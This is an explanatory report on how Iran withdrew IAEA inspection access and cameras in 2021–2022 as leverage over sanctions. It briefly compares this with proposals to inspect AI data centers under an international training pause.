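# Withdrawing Inspection Access as Leverage: Iran's Removal of IAEA Cameras and the Case of AI Data Centers

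## What inspection had Iran accepted, and how binding was it?

In 2021 and 2022, during a dispute over economic sanctions, Iran withdrew in stages much of the access it had given international nuclear inspectors, and in June 2022 it removed their cameras. Its officials said Iran would return to full compliance once the sanctions were lifted. The episode is a well-documented case of a state using inspection access as leverage, and it bears on proposals to place AI data centers under international inspection. Iran had let the inspectors in under three arrangements and had made a different commitment about ending each one.

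The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, or "the Agency"), a UN-linked body in Vienna. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, member states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the Agency check their nuclear material. The Agency looks for diversion, meaning that uranium or plutonium has been moved from a peaceful use, such as a power station, to a weapon or an unknown purpose. Inspectors do this by checking records of the material and taking their own measurements, not by judging a government's intentions.

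### The safeguards agreement of 1974

Iran's safeguards agreement, under which it declares its nuclear material and lets the Agency verify it, entered into force on 15 May 1974. The terms appear in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (1974). Iran keeps records for each accounting zone in its plants and reports every change in stock within thirty days of the end of the month in which it happened. Inspectors compare the reports with the records, take samples and measure the material. Then they do what a shopkeeper does at stocktaking:

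material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − stock that inspectors find

Suppose a plant starts an accounting period with 1,000 kg of uranium, takes in 200 kg and ships out 150 kg. Its books should show 1,050 kg. If inspectors find 1,048 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for, and the inspectors have to judge whether weighing and sampling errors could explain the gap. Seals and cameras support the accounting by showing whether anyone has moved material between visits.

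The agreement gives inspectors fairly narrow access. On routine inspections they may see the records and certain "strategic points" that Iran and the Agency have agreed on beforehand. If the information looks inadequate, the Agency can seek a special inspection, but going to additional places requires Iran's agreement. Iran may also reject individual inspectors. The agreement doesn't cover mines or ore processing. In practice, it also doesn't cover workshops that make centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium by raising its share of the isotope U-235. This is because the agreement covers nuclear material, and a centrifuge contains none until uranium is fed into it.

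The agreement lasts as long as Iran belongs to the NPT, and any amendment needs the consent of both sides. Iran can end it only by leaving the NPT, which allows withdrawal on three months' notice. If the Agency cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, its Board of Governors, on which member states vote, may report the matter to the UN Security Council.

A strict term does not guarantee access, however. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the Agency. The Director General replied that Iran could not suspend the agreement under any circumstances, a position he restated in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). In June 2026 the Board took the same position by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, in a resolution also titled *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).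 *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that the Bushehr power plant is still the only facility inspectors have visited since the bombing. Iran has not renounced the agreement and says it will resume full implementation when legal and actual conditions permit.

### Modified Code 3.1

The Subsidiary Arrangements set out the practical details of the 1974 agreement. Code 3.1 of these arrangements specifies when a state must tell the Agency about a new nuclear facility. The original version let a state wait until 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, by which time the plant might be nearly complete. According to the IAEA, the modified version requires a state to give notice when it decides to build the facility or to authorize construction, whichever comes first, and to provide fuller designs as the project advances.

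Iran and the Agency disagree about whether the modified code is voluntary or legally binding. In a March 2014 statement posted on Iran Watch's site (Iran Watch, 2014), Iran maintained that it had applied the code voluntarily from 2003 and then suspended it in response to Security Council resolutions it considered illegal. In February 2021 Iran again treated the code as voluntary, listing it among the "voluntary transparency measures" it was about to stop. In the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2021), the Director General recounts replying that the code was a legal obligation, that Iran could not modify it unilaterally, and that the safeguards agreement contained no mechanism for suspending it.

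The text favors the Agency. Article 39 of Iran's safeguards agreement with the IAEA allows changes to the Subsidiary Arrangements only if both sides agree. Iran's best reply is that it resumed applying the modified code in 2015 as part of a deal whose measures are all labeled "voluntary". But in that deal Iran also undertook to apply the code for as long as the safeguards agreement remained in force, which is hard to reconcile with a temporary concession.

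Early notice of a new plant matters because it gives inspectors time to visit and confirm where it is. On 12 June 2025 Iran informed the IAEA of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to go the next day, but the agency canceled the visit when the Israeli attacks began. A year later the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location.

### The Additional Protocol

Inspectors who mostly visit places where a state has declared nuclear material have difficulty finding material it has not declared. The Additional Protocol, a further agreement that a state can conclude with the Agency, addresses this by giving the Agency more information and "complementary" access, including to undeclared locations. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2021), the purpose is to provide assurance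 that no undeclared nuclear material exists or to resolve inconsistencies in what the state has reported. Inspectors usually give at least 24 hours' notice, but the minimum is two hours for a place on a site where they are already carrying out certain other checks.

Iran signed its Protocol on 18 December 2003 but has never ratified it. According to an IAEA (2024) report to its Board, Iran applied the Protocol voluntarily until February 2006 and provisionally from 16 January 2016. Provisional application means that a state acts as though the instrument were in force before its legislature has approved it. In its 2014 statement, Iran called the Protocol voluntary and not legally binding.

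Several Security Council resolutions between 2006 and 2010 required Iran to ratify the Protocol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019), and Iran did not comply with most of their provisions. Under the 2015 deal, Iran would seek ratification eight years after the deal took effect, in October 2023, or sooner if the Agency concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use. On the same day, the European Union would end its remaining proliferation-related sanctions and the US administration would ask Congress to end American ones, so both sides' concessions were meant to become permanent together. By 2023 the deal had broken down, and Iran never went beyond applying the Protocol provisionally.

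### The 2015 bargain and the access it added

That deal was the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which Iran concluded on 14 July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, together with the European Union. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program, and the others agreed to lift nuclear-related sanctions. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, sanctions relief came only after the Agency had verified Iran's initial steps.

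The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) set the main limits. For ten years Iran would enrich uranium with no more than 5,060 of its oldest type of centrifuge. For fifteen years it would enrich to no more than 3.67% U-235, compared with roughly 90% for a weapon, and hold no more than 300 kg of the uranium compound that centrifuges process.

These limits lengthen breakout time, which is the time a state needs, once it decides to break a limit, to reach the capability the limit was meant to prevent. Here, that was enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb. Having fewer centrifuges slows enrichment, a smaller stockpile provides less material to start from, and a lower enrichment level leaves more work to do. The Obama administration aimed for a breakout time of about a year, up from an estimated two or three months. Other governments could respond only after they noticed a violation, so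 if detection took two months, they would have ten left to respond.

Much of the added inspection was meant to speed up detection. Inspectors could enter the enrichment sites at Natanz and Fordow daily on request. Online monitors measured enrichment levels as the plants ran, and electronic seals transmitted their status to inspectors on site. The IAEA also tracked materials and parts that the 1974 agreement did not cover: uranium ore concentrate from the mills to the conversion plant, heavy water (used in some reactors well suited to making plutonium), and centrifuge rotor tubes and bellows. Cameras and seals covered the workshops that made these parts. In February 2021 the IAEA could still put Iran's heavy water stock at 131.4 metric tonnes, up 3.4 tonnes from the previous quarter.

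The inspectors depended on continuity of knowledge for items like rotors. This is an unbroken record of what has happened to an item or site, and without it they must start again from nothing. An inspector who loses track of a uranium stock can weigh it again, provided the state presents all of it. But if the record of a rotor workshop stops for six months, inspectors can count only the rotors they see, and cannot tell how many others the workshop made and sent elsewhere. How much a monitoring gap matters, meaning a period for which inspectors have no record or none they can see, depends on what they were watching. After Iran removed the equipment in 2022, the Agency judged that it could not restore its knowledge of centrifuge, heavy water and ore concentrate production, according to the IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025).

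The JCPOA measures were to last fifteen years for daily access, twenty for monitoring rotors and bellows, and twenty-five for monitoring ore concentrate, so the last would have run until January 2041. Their legal footing was much weaker than those dates suggest. The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* describes all parties' commitments as "voluntary measures". It also records Iran's statement that it would treat any return of the lifted sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments "in whole or in part".

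The UN Security Council did not clearly make the inspection terms legally binding. *Resolution 2231 (2015)* "endorses" the deal and "calls upon" states to support it. The Council uses the word "decides" for binding measures, and in this resolution that word applies mainly to the sanctions. One paragraph does say that Iran "shall cooperate fully" with the Agency to resolve outstanding issues, and a lawyer could argue that this created an obligation. The resolution's strongest enforcement mechanism was a penalty called snapback. If a participant complained of serious non-performance, the earlier UN sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote.

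### The US exit and Iran's response

President Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018, and the United States reimposed its sanctions. Iran stayed in the deal for another year. On 8 May 2019 it announced that it was halting some of its measures, citing paragraphs 26 and 36 of the JCPOA as the source of its right to do so. Paragraph 26 records Iran's 2015 warning about renewed sanctions, but the other parties' agreement to record it did not quite give Iran a right to act on it. Paragraph 36 does let a complaining party stop performing its commitments after a dispute procedure of about five weeks, so Iran's position was arguable.

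Iran exceeded the deal's nuclear limits before it restricted inspections. The IAEA verified on 1 July 2019 that Iran's enriched uranium stock had passed the 300 kg ceiling, and a week later that enrichment had gone above 3.67%. Iran resumed enrichment at Fordow that November. In January 2020 it declared itself free of all operational restrictions, and a year later it was enriching to 20%. By mid-February 2021 its stock was more than fourteen times the permitted amount.

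The Agency could report all this in detail because Iran had left the inspectors' access largely intact. In its January 2020 announcement, Iran had promised to keep cooperating with them as before. On 23 February 2021, under a law that parliament had passed two months earlier, Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the modified code and the JCPOA's monitoring measures, but said it would continue to implement the 1974 agreement in full. Davenport (2021), in *Iran, IAEA Reach Monitoring Agreement*, describes the law as a way to press Washington to lift sanctions faster.

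Proposals for a training pause, an agreed halt or cap on training the most capable AI models, depend in much the same way on the consent of the host state, where the data centers are located. Under one possible arrangement, an access-for-training exchange, a state would accept inspections of its data centers and could then resume training that the pause had stopped. Inspectors would see only what the host state continued to let them see. No treaty in force obliges states to open their data centers to international inspectors, so AI has no counterpart to Iran's 1974 safeguards agreement. Unless negotiators created one, access might depend on the deal alone, as the cameras in Iran's centrifuge workshops did, and a dispute over the other side's promises could be enough to end it.

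## What did Iran withdraw in 2021 and 2022?

Iran cut back inspection over just under sixteen months, and most of the Agency's cameras stayed up for nearly all of that time. In February 2021 Iran stopped inspectors from seeing the recordings. That summer it kept them from servicing the equipment, and in June 2022 it told them to take the equipment down.

### The December 2020 law

Iran's parliament set the timetable in the "Strategic Action Plan to Lift Sanctions and Protect Iranian Nation's Interests", which it finished passing on 2 December 2020. The Guardian Council, which vets Iranian legislation, approved it the same day. According to Rome (2023), in *Iran's Misunderstood Nuclear Law*, 251 of the 260 members present voted for it. Most of the few who opposed it in public thought it too mild.

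The National Iranian American Council's *Iranian Parliament Bill on Nuclear Program* gives the full text of the law in English. Much of the law concerns enrichment. For example, it required Iran's atomic energy organization to produce at least 120 kg of 20% enriched uranium a year and to start running 1,000 more advanced centrifuges within three months. Article 6 required the government to stop all inspection beyond the safeguards agreement two months after enactment unless the other parties to the JCPOA had met their commitments, banking relations were normal, and Iran could sell its oil freely and bring the proceeds home. Under Article 9, officials who refused to carry out the law faced criminal penalties.

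The conditions in Article 6 concern results as well as legal acts. Washington could have formally lifted every sanction and still not have met the conditions if foreign banks had kept avoiding Iranian business.

The law has no article on how inspections would resume. Article 7 says only that if the other parties "fully remove" sanctions, including those over Iran's military programs and human rights record, the government must report this to parliament, whose committees will assess the report. Iran was clearer in an explanatory note, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication dated 29 January 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021). Iran called its measures "reversible" if the other parties implemented their commitments and fully removed the sanctions. The note also gives the law's effective date as 25 December 2020, sixty days before 23 February 2021.

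President Hassan Rouhani's government had opposed the law, which it thought would obstruct talks on reviving the JCPOA, but it promised to comply. Accounts differ on what prompted the law. *JCPOA Faces "Fatal Blow"*, on the US Institute of Peace's Iran Primer website, describes the later withholding of camera footage as retaliation for the killing of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020. In Rome's more persuasive chronology, parliament had been working on the bill since June and had already approved a draft in early November, so the killing could have hastened the law but not caused it.

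### Eight measures to end on 23 February

Iran told the Agency on 29 January 2021 that it would apply the law. Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, replied on 11 February that inspectors might then be unable to recover the knowledge they would need to resume their work later. He offered to travel to Tehran to look for an arrangement compatible with Iranian law.

Iran's formal notice followed on 15 February, in a letter that the IAEA quoted to its Board. Iran would stop eight "voluntary transparency measures" on 23 February. Two of the eight were the Additional Protocol and modified Code 3.1. The other six came from the JCPOA:

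- the use of modern monitoring technology and the long-term presence of inspectors
- transparency about uranium ore concentrate
- transparency about enrichment
- transparency about the manufacture of centrifuge components
- access under the terms of the JCPOA
- monitoring and verification of the voluntary measures in general

Iran did not apply everything on the list. It kept issuing long-term visas to inspectors and giving them working space at nuclear sites. But the IAEA lost a great deal of information and access, which it detailed in an annex to its September 2021 report. Iran no longer declared how many rotor tubes and bellows it made, or how much heavy water and ore concentrate. Inspectors could not visit places outside the declared program under the Additional Protocol. They still visited the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow regularly, but could no longer do so daily on request.

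The Agency's uranium figures also became less exact. In mid-February 2021 inspectors had verified a total stock of 2,967.8 kg. For the end of August they could only estimate the stock, at 2,441.3 kg, because they could now measure enriched uranium only after operators had removed it from the machines. For the material still inside, the Agency relied on Iran's estimates until the annual stocktaking under the safeguards agreement.

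### The understanding of 21 February 2021

Two days before the deadline, Grossi reached a compromise in Tehran with Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran. In a short joint statement, they agreed that Iran would go on implementing the safeguards agreement "fully and without limitation", and that the Agency would continue its "necessary verification and monitoring activities" for up to three months, as specified in a technical annex. The two sides would keep the arrangement under review. They did not publish the annex.

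Later IAEA reports describe the arrangement, which covered the surveillance cameras that the Agency did not need for the safeguards agreement, an online monitor of enrichment levels at the main Natanz plant, and a flow meter at the Khondab heavy water plant. All of this equipment kept running, but the recordings were stored under seal in Iran and inspectors could not view them. Inspectors would periodically check that each device was working and replace the storage media. If Iran returned to its JCPOA commitments, the Agency would receive the recordings and use them to reconstruct what it had missed.

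Under the Agency's standard practice, equipment that does not regularly transmit data to Vienna must be serviced at least every three months. Iran could therefore weaken the record by refusing servicing visits, even if it left the cameras in place.

On 21 February, Davenport reported at the time, Iran's atomic energy organization said it would give the Agency the data if sanctions relief came, but threatened to erase it if the JCPOA sanctions were not fully removed within three months. Kazem Gharibabadi, Iran's ambassador to the Agency, repeated the threat on 11 March. *Envoy Highlights Three-Month Moratorium to Stop Voluntary Acceptance of IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), from Iran's state news agency, IRNA, reports that he said Iran would hand over the records if it decided to resume its commitments, which it would do only after the US fully removed its sanctions. Otherwise, he said, Iran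 would delete everything at the end of the third month.

The published joint statement does not mention handing over or deleting the recordings. Iran's stated condition for releasing them also varied somewhat. The atomic energy organization referred to the JCPOA sanctions, while Gharibabadi referred to US sanctions in general. Article 7 of the law also covers human rights sanctions, which the JCPOA had never promised to lift. A US negotiator could reasonably have wondered which sanctions had to be lifted before Iran would release the recordings.

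Grossi said in May that the recordings remained "under the custody of the Agency at every site", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA, Iran extend technical understanding until 24 June* (2021). But those sites were in Iran, so Iran could have destroyed the recordings at any time. An Agency seal cannot stop a government from opening a container, but it shows whether someone has, so Iran would have had trouble hiding the destruction.

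The understanding met immediate resistance in Iran. The government argued that the understanding was consistent with Article 6 because the Agency would see the footage only if the parties reached a new deal. According to the Crisis Group, a conflict research organization, parliament filed a complaint with the judiciary calling the agreement "a clear violation of the law". The cameras kept recording despite the complaint. Rome sides with parliament because the law ordered an end to the extra inspections and the government had negotiated a way to keep part of them.

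### Extension, lapse and the September deal

The three months ran out on 24 May 2021, while Iran and the other JCPOA parties were negotiating in Vienna. Grossi and Salehi agreed that day that for another month the equipment would run and Iran would keep the data. Iran's Supreme National Security Council (2021), the body that normally decides nuclear policy, said the extension was meant to give the negotiations more time. Iran did not carry out the deletion it had announced.

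Four days later, in a letter of 28 May, Iran told the Agency that the understanding had expired and that it had decided not to extend it. Iran said it had merely decided not to erase the data for up to one month. Grossi had described an agreement between the two sides, and he later argued that ending it required the consent of both, but on Iran's account it was keeping the recordings by its own decision, which it could change.

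Grossi wrote to Iran on 17 June to ask what would happen after 24 June. The IAEA reported on 25 June that Iran had not replied. Three days later, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran-IAEA cooperation unclear as 'technical understanding' expires*, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman said the government had made no new decision on continuing the arrangement or deleting the data. Iran told the IAEA informally that the equipment was still running and the data was still stored, but inspectors had been unable to confirm this since 25 May.

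The limit on servicing then began to affect monitoring. Grossi wrote on 16 August that the three months would end around 24 August and asked for access to all the relevant locations between 21 and 29 August, but inspectors did not get it. On 7 September the Agency told its Board that Iran had failed to engage on the matter "at all" for several months. The Agency's confidence that it could maintain continuity of knowledge had been declining before 24 August and had fallen significantly since.

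By then Iran had a new president, Ebrahim Raisi, and a new nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami. Grossi met Eslami in Tehran on 12 September, and the IAEA published their joint statement. It allowed inspectors to service "the identified equipment" and replace its storage media, which would stay in Iran under the seals of both sides. The statement set no expiry date and did not mention deletion. It came just in time for both sides, because a critical resolution by the IAEA's Board could have ended hopes of resuming the wider nuclear talks, according to Euronews (2021).

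Inspectors serviced the equipment from 20 to 22 September, about four weeks late. Iran let them return every three months until June 2022. The one exception was a workshop at Karaj, near Tehran, and as a result the Agency permanently lost part of the record.

### The lost recordings at Karaj

Four Agency cameras monitored the Karaj workshop, which made rotor tubes and bellows for centrifuges. On 23 June 2021, the day before the extended understanding lapsed, an apparent sabotage attack damaged the site. Iran blamed Israel and then removed all four cameras.

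The Agency asked to examine the cameras on 9 July and again on 12 August. Iran answered on 30 August, and on 4 September, more than ten weeks after the attack, inspectors saw the cameras at the offices of the atomic energy organization. One was in pieces, one was severely damaged and two looked intact. Inspectors recovered the storage media from three of the cameras and sealed the media without viewing the data, so they could not tell whether it was readable. The recording unit and storage medium of the destroyed camera were missing.

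Iran's atomic energy organization maintained that the sabotage had destroyed the records. *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute* (Masterson, 2022) reports that Grossi doubted a data unit could vanish and called it "very strange". No public evidence settles the question. An explosion could destroy a storage unit, but Iran had sole possession of the wreckage for ten weeks, long enough for someone to remove a part.

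The months after the attack probably mattered more than the missing unit. Iran would not let the Agency install new cameras, and on 26 September it refused inspectors entry to the workshop. Grossi protested that this broke the joint statement of 12 September. Gharibabadi answered that Karaj was still under security and judicial investigation, and that the two sides had chosen the phrase "identified equipment" to exclude it. The published statement does not list the equipment, so its wording alone does not show who was right.

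Meanwhile, production at the workshop seems to have resumed. Masterson cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that it restarted in August and that by mid-November the workshop had made parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges. That is about enough for one cascade, a group of centrifuges that pass uranium from one to the next. On 1 December the Agency confirmed that Iran had begun enriching at Fordow with a cascade of 166 advanced machines. When a reporter asked Grossi whether they came from Karaj, he said "it would be a logical conclusion". The Agency's formal position was more cautious. It later wrote that it could not rule out production before the new cameras were installed.

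Talks in Tehran on 23 November failed. The Biden administration said it would call a special session of the Board if Iran had not restored access by the end of the year, and Grossi and Eslami reached an agreement on 15 December. Under the terms the IAEA published, the Agency would first let Iranian security and judicial officials examine a sample camera on 19 December, with inspectors present. This was a response to Iran's allegation that saboteurs had used the Agency's cameras to prepare the June attack. Grossi called the allegation "absurd", and *UN Watchdog Says Iran Will Allow New Cameras At Nuclear Site* (Gambrell, 2021) notes that Iran offered no evidence for it.

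The new cameras were working around the turn of the year, and Iran kept their footage too. For about six months nobody outside Iran had any record of what the workshop made. Iran later moved the machinery to a new workshop at Natanz, and allowed cameras both there and at a new workshop in Isfahan.

The Agency concluded that it could no longer recover full continuity of knowledge about rotor and bellows production since February 2021. If Iran returned to the JCPOA and declared its stock of these parts, inspectors could still check the declaration against the surviving footage and everything else they knew.

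### The censure and the removal of the cameras

Iran's next step followed a dispute over its safeguards agreement. Inspectors had found uranium particles at three places Iran had never declared, and Grossi reported at the end of May 2022 that Iran's explanations were not technically credible. Iran suggested that a third party might have contaminated the sites. It gave the Agency no evidence for this, according to the Arms Control Association, a US research and advocacy group.

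On 8 June the Board adopted a resolution censuring Iran by 30 votes to 2, with Russia and China against and 3 abstentions. The IAEA's *NPT safeguards agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) is fairly mild. In it, the Board expressed "profound concern" at Iran's insufficient cooperation and called on it to resolve the issues without delay, but imposed no penalty and did not refer the matter to the Security Council. Iran's foreign ministry nevertheless condemned the resolution as political and said its sponsors would be responsible for the consequences.

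On 8 June, before the vote, Iran's atomic energy organization announced that it would switch off the cameras trained on the enrichment monitor and the flow meter, according to *Iran to turn off IAEA surveillance cameras operating outside safeguards agreement* (2022), from the Iranian state television channel Press TV. In a letter that day, Iran told the Agency that the cameras, the enrichment monitor and the flow meter in use "beyond Iran's CSA commitments" (its 1974 comprehensive safeguards agreement) would be removed. Iran also asked for inspectors to be present.

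The Agency's own staff began dismantling the system on 9 June at the Tehran Research Centre and two centrifuge workshops in Isfahan. By 11 June they had taken down 27 cameras, the enrichment monitor at Natanz and the flow meter at Khondab. The equipment and the recordings stayed at each location under Agency seals. Grossi told reporters on 9 June that "40 something" cameras would remain. The Agency used those cameras under the safeguards agreement, according to World Nuclear News' *Iran to remove monitoring cameras*. Iran had therefore had roughly two in every five cameras removed.

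The 27 cameras differed from the others mainly in their location. Many had watched places where Iran made or tested centrifuge parts, which left no uranium for inspectors to weigh afterwards. Until June 2022 the cameras had at least been recording footage that the Agency might one day see, and their removal ended that recording.

Grossi said that if the existing data stayed under seal and the Agency could reinstall its equipment within three to four weeks, it might still be able to judge whether Iran's future declarations were consistent. After that, he said, the loss of monitoring would be "a fatal blow" to reviving the JCPOA. The parties would need to know how many centrifuges Iran had before they could agree on how many it should give up, and the Agency could no longer give them an accurate count.

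The limit of three to four weeks was a technical estimate. Grossi explained that inspectors knew the facilities and their production capacities, so they could estimate production during a short gap. Suppose a hypothetical workshop can make at most 20 rotors a week. After three weeks, inspectors know that it has made between zero and 60. After twelve weeks, the range is zero to 240, and 240 rotors are more than enough for a whole cascade. These ranges also assume that the workshop has not expanded and that Iran has not opened another one. Both assumptions become less certain each week.

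The cameras had still not been reinstalled by 25 July, when Eslami said all 27 would stay off until the parties restored the 2015 deal, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Seals Cameras Installed At Nuclear Facilities By UN Watchdog* (2022). Grossi had wanted the cameras back first, so that it would be possible to verify a restored deal.

### What Iran left in place

Throughout, Iran said it was honoring the safeguards agreement, and inspectors kept most of their access under it. They could count the cascades at Natanz and Fordow and see what was going into them. The Agency verified that Iran began enriching uranium to 60% in April 2021, and in May 2022 it could still estimate that Iran had about 43 kg at that level. According to the Arms Control Association, that was enough for one bomb if Iran enriched it further.

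Iran did not cooperate fully. After an incident at the main Natanz plant on 11 April 2021, it kept inspectors out of the area between the cascades for a limited period, citing safety and security. It continued to refuse to apply modified Code 3.1, which the Agency regards as part of Iran's safeguards obligations. Iran said in 2021 that it had no plans for a new nuclear facility in the near future, and offered to seek a mutually acceptable solution. The three undeclared sites also remained unexplained.

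Iran let inspectors keep their access to its declared uranium but stopped them from monitoring the equipment that could enrich more.

| Step | What Iran withdrew | What inspectors could still recover | Iran's stated condition for reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 February 2021 | Additional Protocol visits, modified Code 3.1, daily access, production declarations, and sight of the JCPOA recordings | The recorded activity in full, if Iran released the recordings; not what they would have seen on the missed visits | Full removal of sanctions; otherwise deletion after three months |
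| 25 May to 19 September 2021 | Servicing of the monitoring equipment, and from 24 June any formal promise to keep the data | Probably most of the recordings, if the equipment had kept working | None; Iran said in June that it had not decided |
| 23 June to late December 2021 | All four cameras at Karaj, and entry to the workshop | Footage up to 23 June from three cameras, if readable; no footage from the following six months | An end to its security investigation; in December it accepted new cameras after examining a sample |
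| 8 to 11 June 2022 | 27 cameras, the Natanz enrichment monitor and the Khondab flow meter | Earlier recordings under seal; a consistent account of production only if the equipment returned within three to four weeks | Restoration of the 2015 deal |

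## How does withdrawing inspection create bargaining power?

Iran offered the sealed recordings in return for an end to sanctions, which looks like bargaining, but its government describes the withdrawal as a lawful response to an American breach. Others have suspected that Iran had something to hide, or that its parliament mainly wanted to hurt President Rouhani. The motive affects what could bring inspectors back. A government that withholds access as leverage should restore it if it is offered enough in return. If the government is hiding a workshop, it has reason to refuse until it has moved the machines.

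### Was leverage the aim?

Iranian officials stated their terms openly. In February 2021, Iran first threatened to delete the recordings. A few days later, its nuclear chief, Salehi, said the cameras would come down too, according to IRNA's *Iran to Disable IAEA Cameras If Sanctions Not Lifted in 3 Months* (2021). The US Institute of Peace (USIP) quotes an American television interview from that March in which the interviewer asked Salehi whether destroying the recordings would also destroy transparency. He answered that the issue was easy to resolve: "Come back to the JCPOA".

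Iran kept making the demand after the government that first made it left office. In December 2021, under President Raisi, an Iranian official said that the Agency would not see images from the Karaj workshop until sanctions ended, according to The News International's *Iran says UN can't see nuclear images until sanctions end*. In April 2022, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organization again refused to release footage without a new deal and said Iran might delete it, according to Iran International's *Iran Says It May Delete Camera Footage Of Nuclear Sites*.

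Iran bases its own account on paragraphs 26 and 36 of the JCPOA. Iran and its critics disagree about whether it used the dispute procedure in paragraph 36 before reducing its compliance. In a letter published by Iran's Mission to the UN (2025), Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi says Iran invoked the procedure on 10 May 2018, two days after the American withdrawal. The JCPOA's Joint Commission met on 25 May, the foreign ministers met on 6 July, and Iran waited until May 2019 to stop meeting any of its commitments. According to the letter, France, Germany and the United Kingdom answer that Iran activated the procedure only in July 2020 and that no participant recognized an earlier attempt.

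Wolters Kluwer's *The Dispute Resolution Mechanism that Could Lead to the Snap Back* goes further and argues that Iran skipped the procedure altogether and chose its own remedy. But the article leaves out the 2018 meetings. Araghchi's letter quotes the chair's statement that the Commission met on 25 May at Iran's request to review the implications of the American withdrawal. A request to review implications is not clearly a formal complaint, so the Europeans' position has some merit, but Iran did more than the article acknowledges.

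A legal right to withdraw inspection access would not rule out leverage as the motive. A tenant who is entitled to withhold rent may still do so to get the landlord to repair the roof. Araghchi wrote that Iran's measures "were intended to preserve the deal by compelling compliance", so the purpose of the remedy was pressure. Parliament's law went beyond any remedy by also demanding an end to human rights sanctions.

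The evidence for concealment is strongest at Karaj. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Continues Blocking IAEA Access* reports that Iran turned inspectors away from the workshop once in September 2021 and twice in October. Karimi and Debre's *Iran's nuclear chief admits removal of damaged IAEA cameras* reports that Eslami, Salehi's successor, presented the removal of the damaged cameras as a response to other countries' broken commitments. Other officials cited sabotage and a security investigation. These explanations could all be true, but together they make it harder to know why Iran kept the workshop unwatched for six months.

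Concealment is a weaker explanation for the program as a whole. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2021), in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report*, warned that inspectors were losing the ability to detect whether Iran was diverting assets to undeclared facilities. That loss was real, but it doesn't show that Iran wanted it. If Iran had been determined to hide production, it could have switched off every camera in February 2021. Instead, it left most of them running for fifteen months, with the recordings under the Agency's seals. Those recordings could have exposed any cheating at those sites, unless Iran had already decided to destroy them. This argument applies only until June 2022, when the recording stopped.

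Domestic politics helps explain the timing. Rouhani's chief of staff said in December 2020 that hardliners were attacking the government to win the June 2021 presidential election, according to RFE/RL's *Will Iranian Moderates' Attempt To Deal With Biden On Nuclear Agreement*. The article also cites an Iranian analyst who thought parliament wanted to block a deal between Rouhani and Biden and let conservatives take credit for a later one. The deadline suited that purpose because it fell about a month after Biden took office, which the Arms Control Association's *Iran Passes Nuclear Law* called a narrow window.

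Factional rivalry cannot fully explain the policy, though, because conservatives won the presidency in 2021 and kept it. Iran International's *Khamenei Praises 'Revolutionary Parliament' For Tough Nuclear Bill* reports that the Supreme Leader was still commending the law in May 2023. Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, the speaker who led the hardliners, had said from the start that the law would get American sanctions lifted. The factions seem to have disagreed more about who should bargain, and when, than about whether to bargain. Leverage is therefore the best explanation of why Iran preserved the recordings and withheld them, even though parliament had its own reasons for setting an early deadline and concealment remains possible at Karaj.

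### The recordings as a hostage

The unseen recordings worked somewhat like a hostage. Iran could easily keep them, since they were storage media in sealed containers. The other side valued them highly. Grossi said in February 2021 that with the recordings the Agency would know "exactly how many components were fabricated". Nobody could replace them once Iran had deleted them.

A hypothetical example shows why such recordings matter. Suppose a workshop can make 100 centrifuge rotors a month and inspectors see nothing for 16 months. It could have made anywhere from zero to 1,600 rotors. If inspectors then count 900 new centrifuges in the enrichment halls, each needing one new rotor, up to 700 more rotors could be somewhere else, enough for about four cascades of the size Iran was installing. If the host state releases complete recordings that show 900 rotors leaving the workshop, inspectors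 can rule out the other 700. If it deletes the recordings, inspectors may never be able to rule them out, even if the workshop never made them.

The host state gains from this uncertainty whether or not it has cheated. It also gains by waiting, because the possible number of missing rotors grows by 100 every month. However, the recordings can establish the count only for the workshops the cameras covered. The IAEA reported that in February 2021 Iran was already making rotor tubes from carbon fiber that was not under continuous Agency surveillance. Inspectors therefore could not rule out a second, hidden workshop by tracking the raw material.

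In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson examined how a supplier can safely build specialized equipment for a single customer who might later back out. One answer is for the customer to offer a hostage, meaning something valuable, such as a bond, that it will lose if it breaks the contract. Williamson added that the best hostage is one its owner values highly and its holder has no use for, because the holder is then less tempted to keep it. Iran's recordings meet that test fairly well, since Iran had little use for footage of its own workshops.

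The comparison fails in other respects. Williamson's customer hands over a hostage to make its own promise believable, whereas Iran withheld something the Agency wanted in order to extract a concession from the United States. To make a pledge of Williamson's kind, Iran would have had to put the recordings beyond its own reach, perhaps in a third country. The Agency also could not lift sanctions itself, so Iran was relying on the US and European governments to care enough about the Agency's knowledge to make concessions for it.

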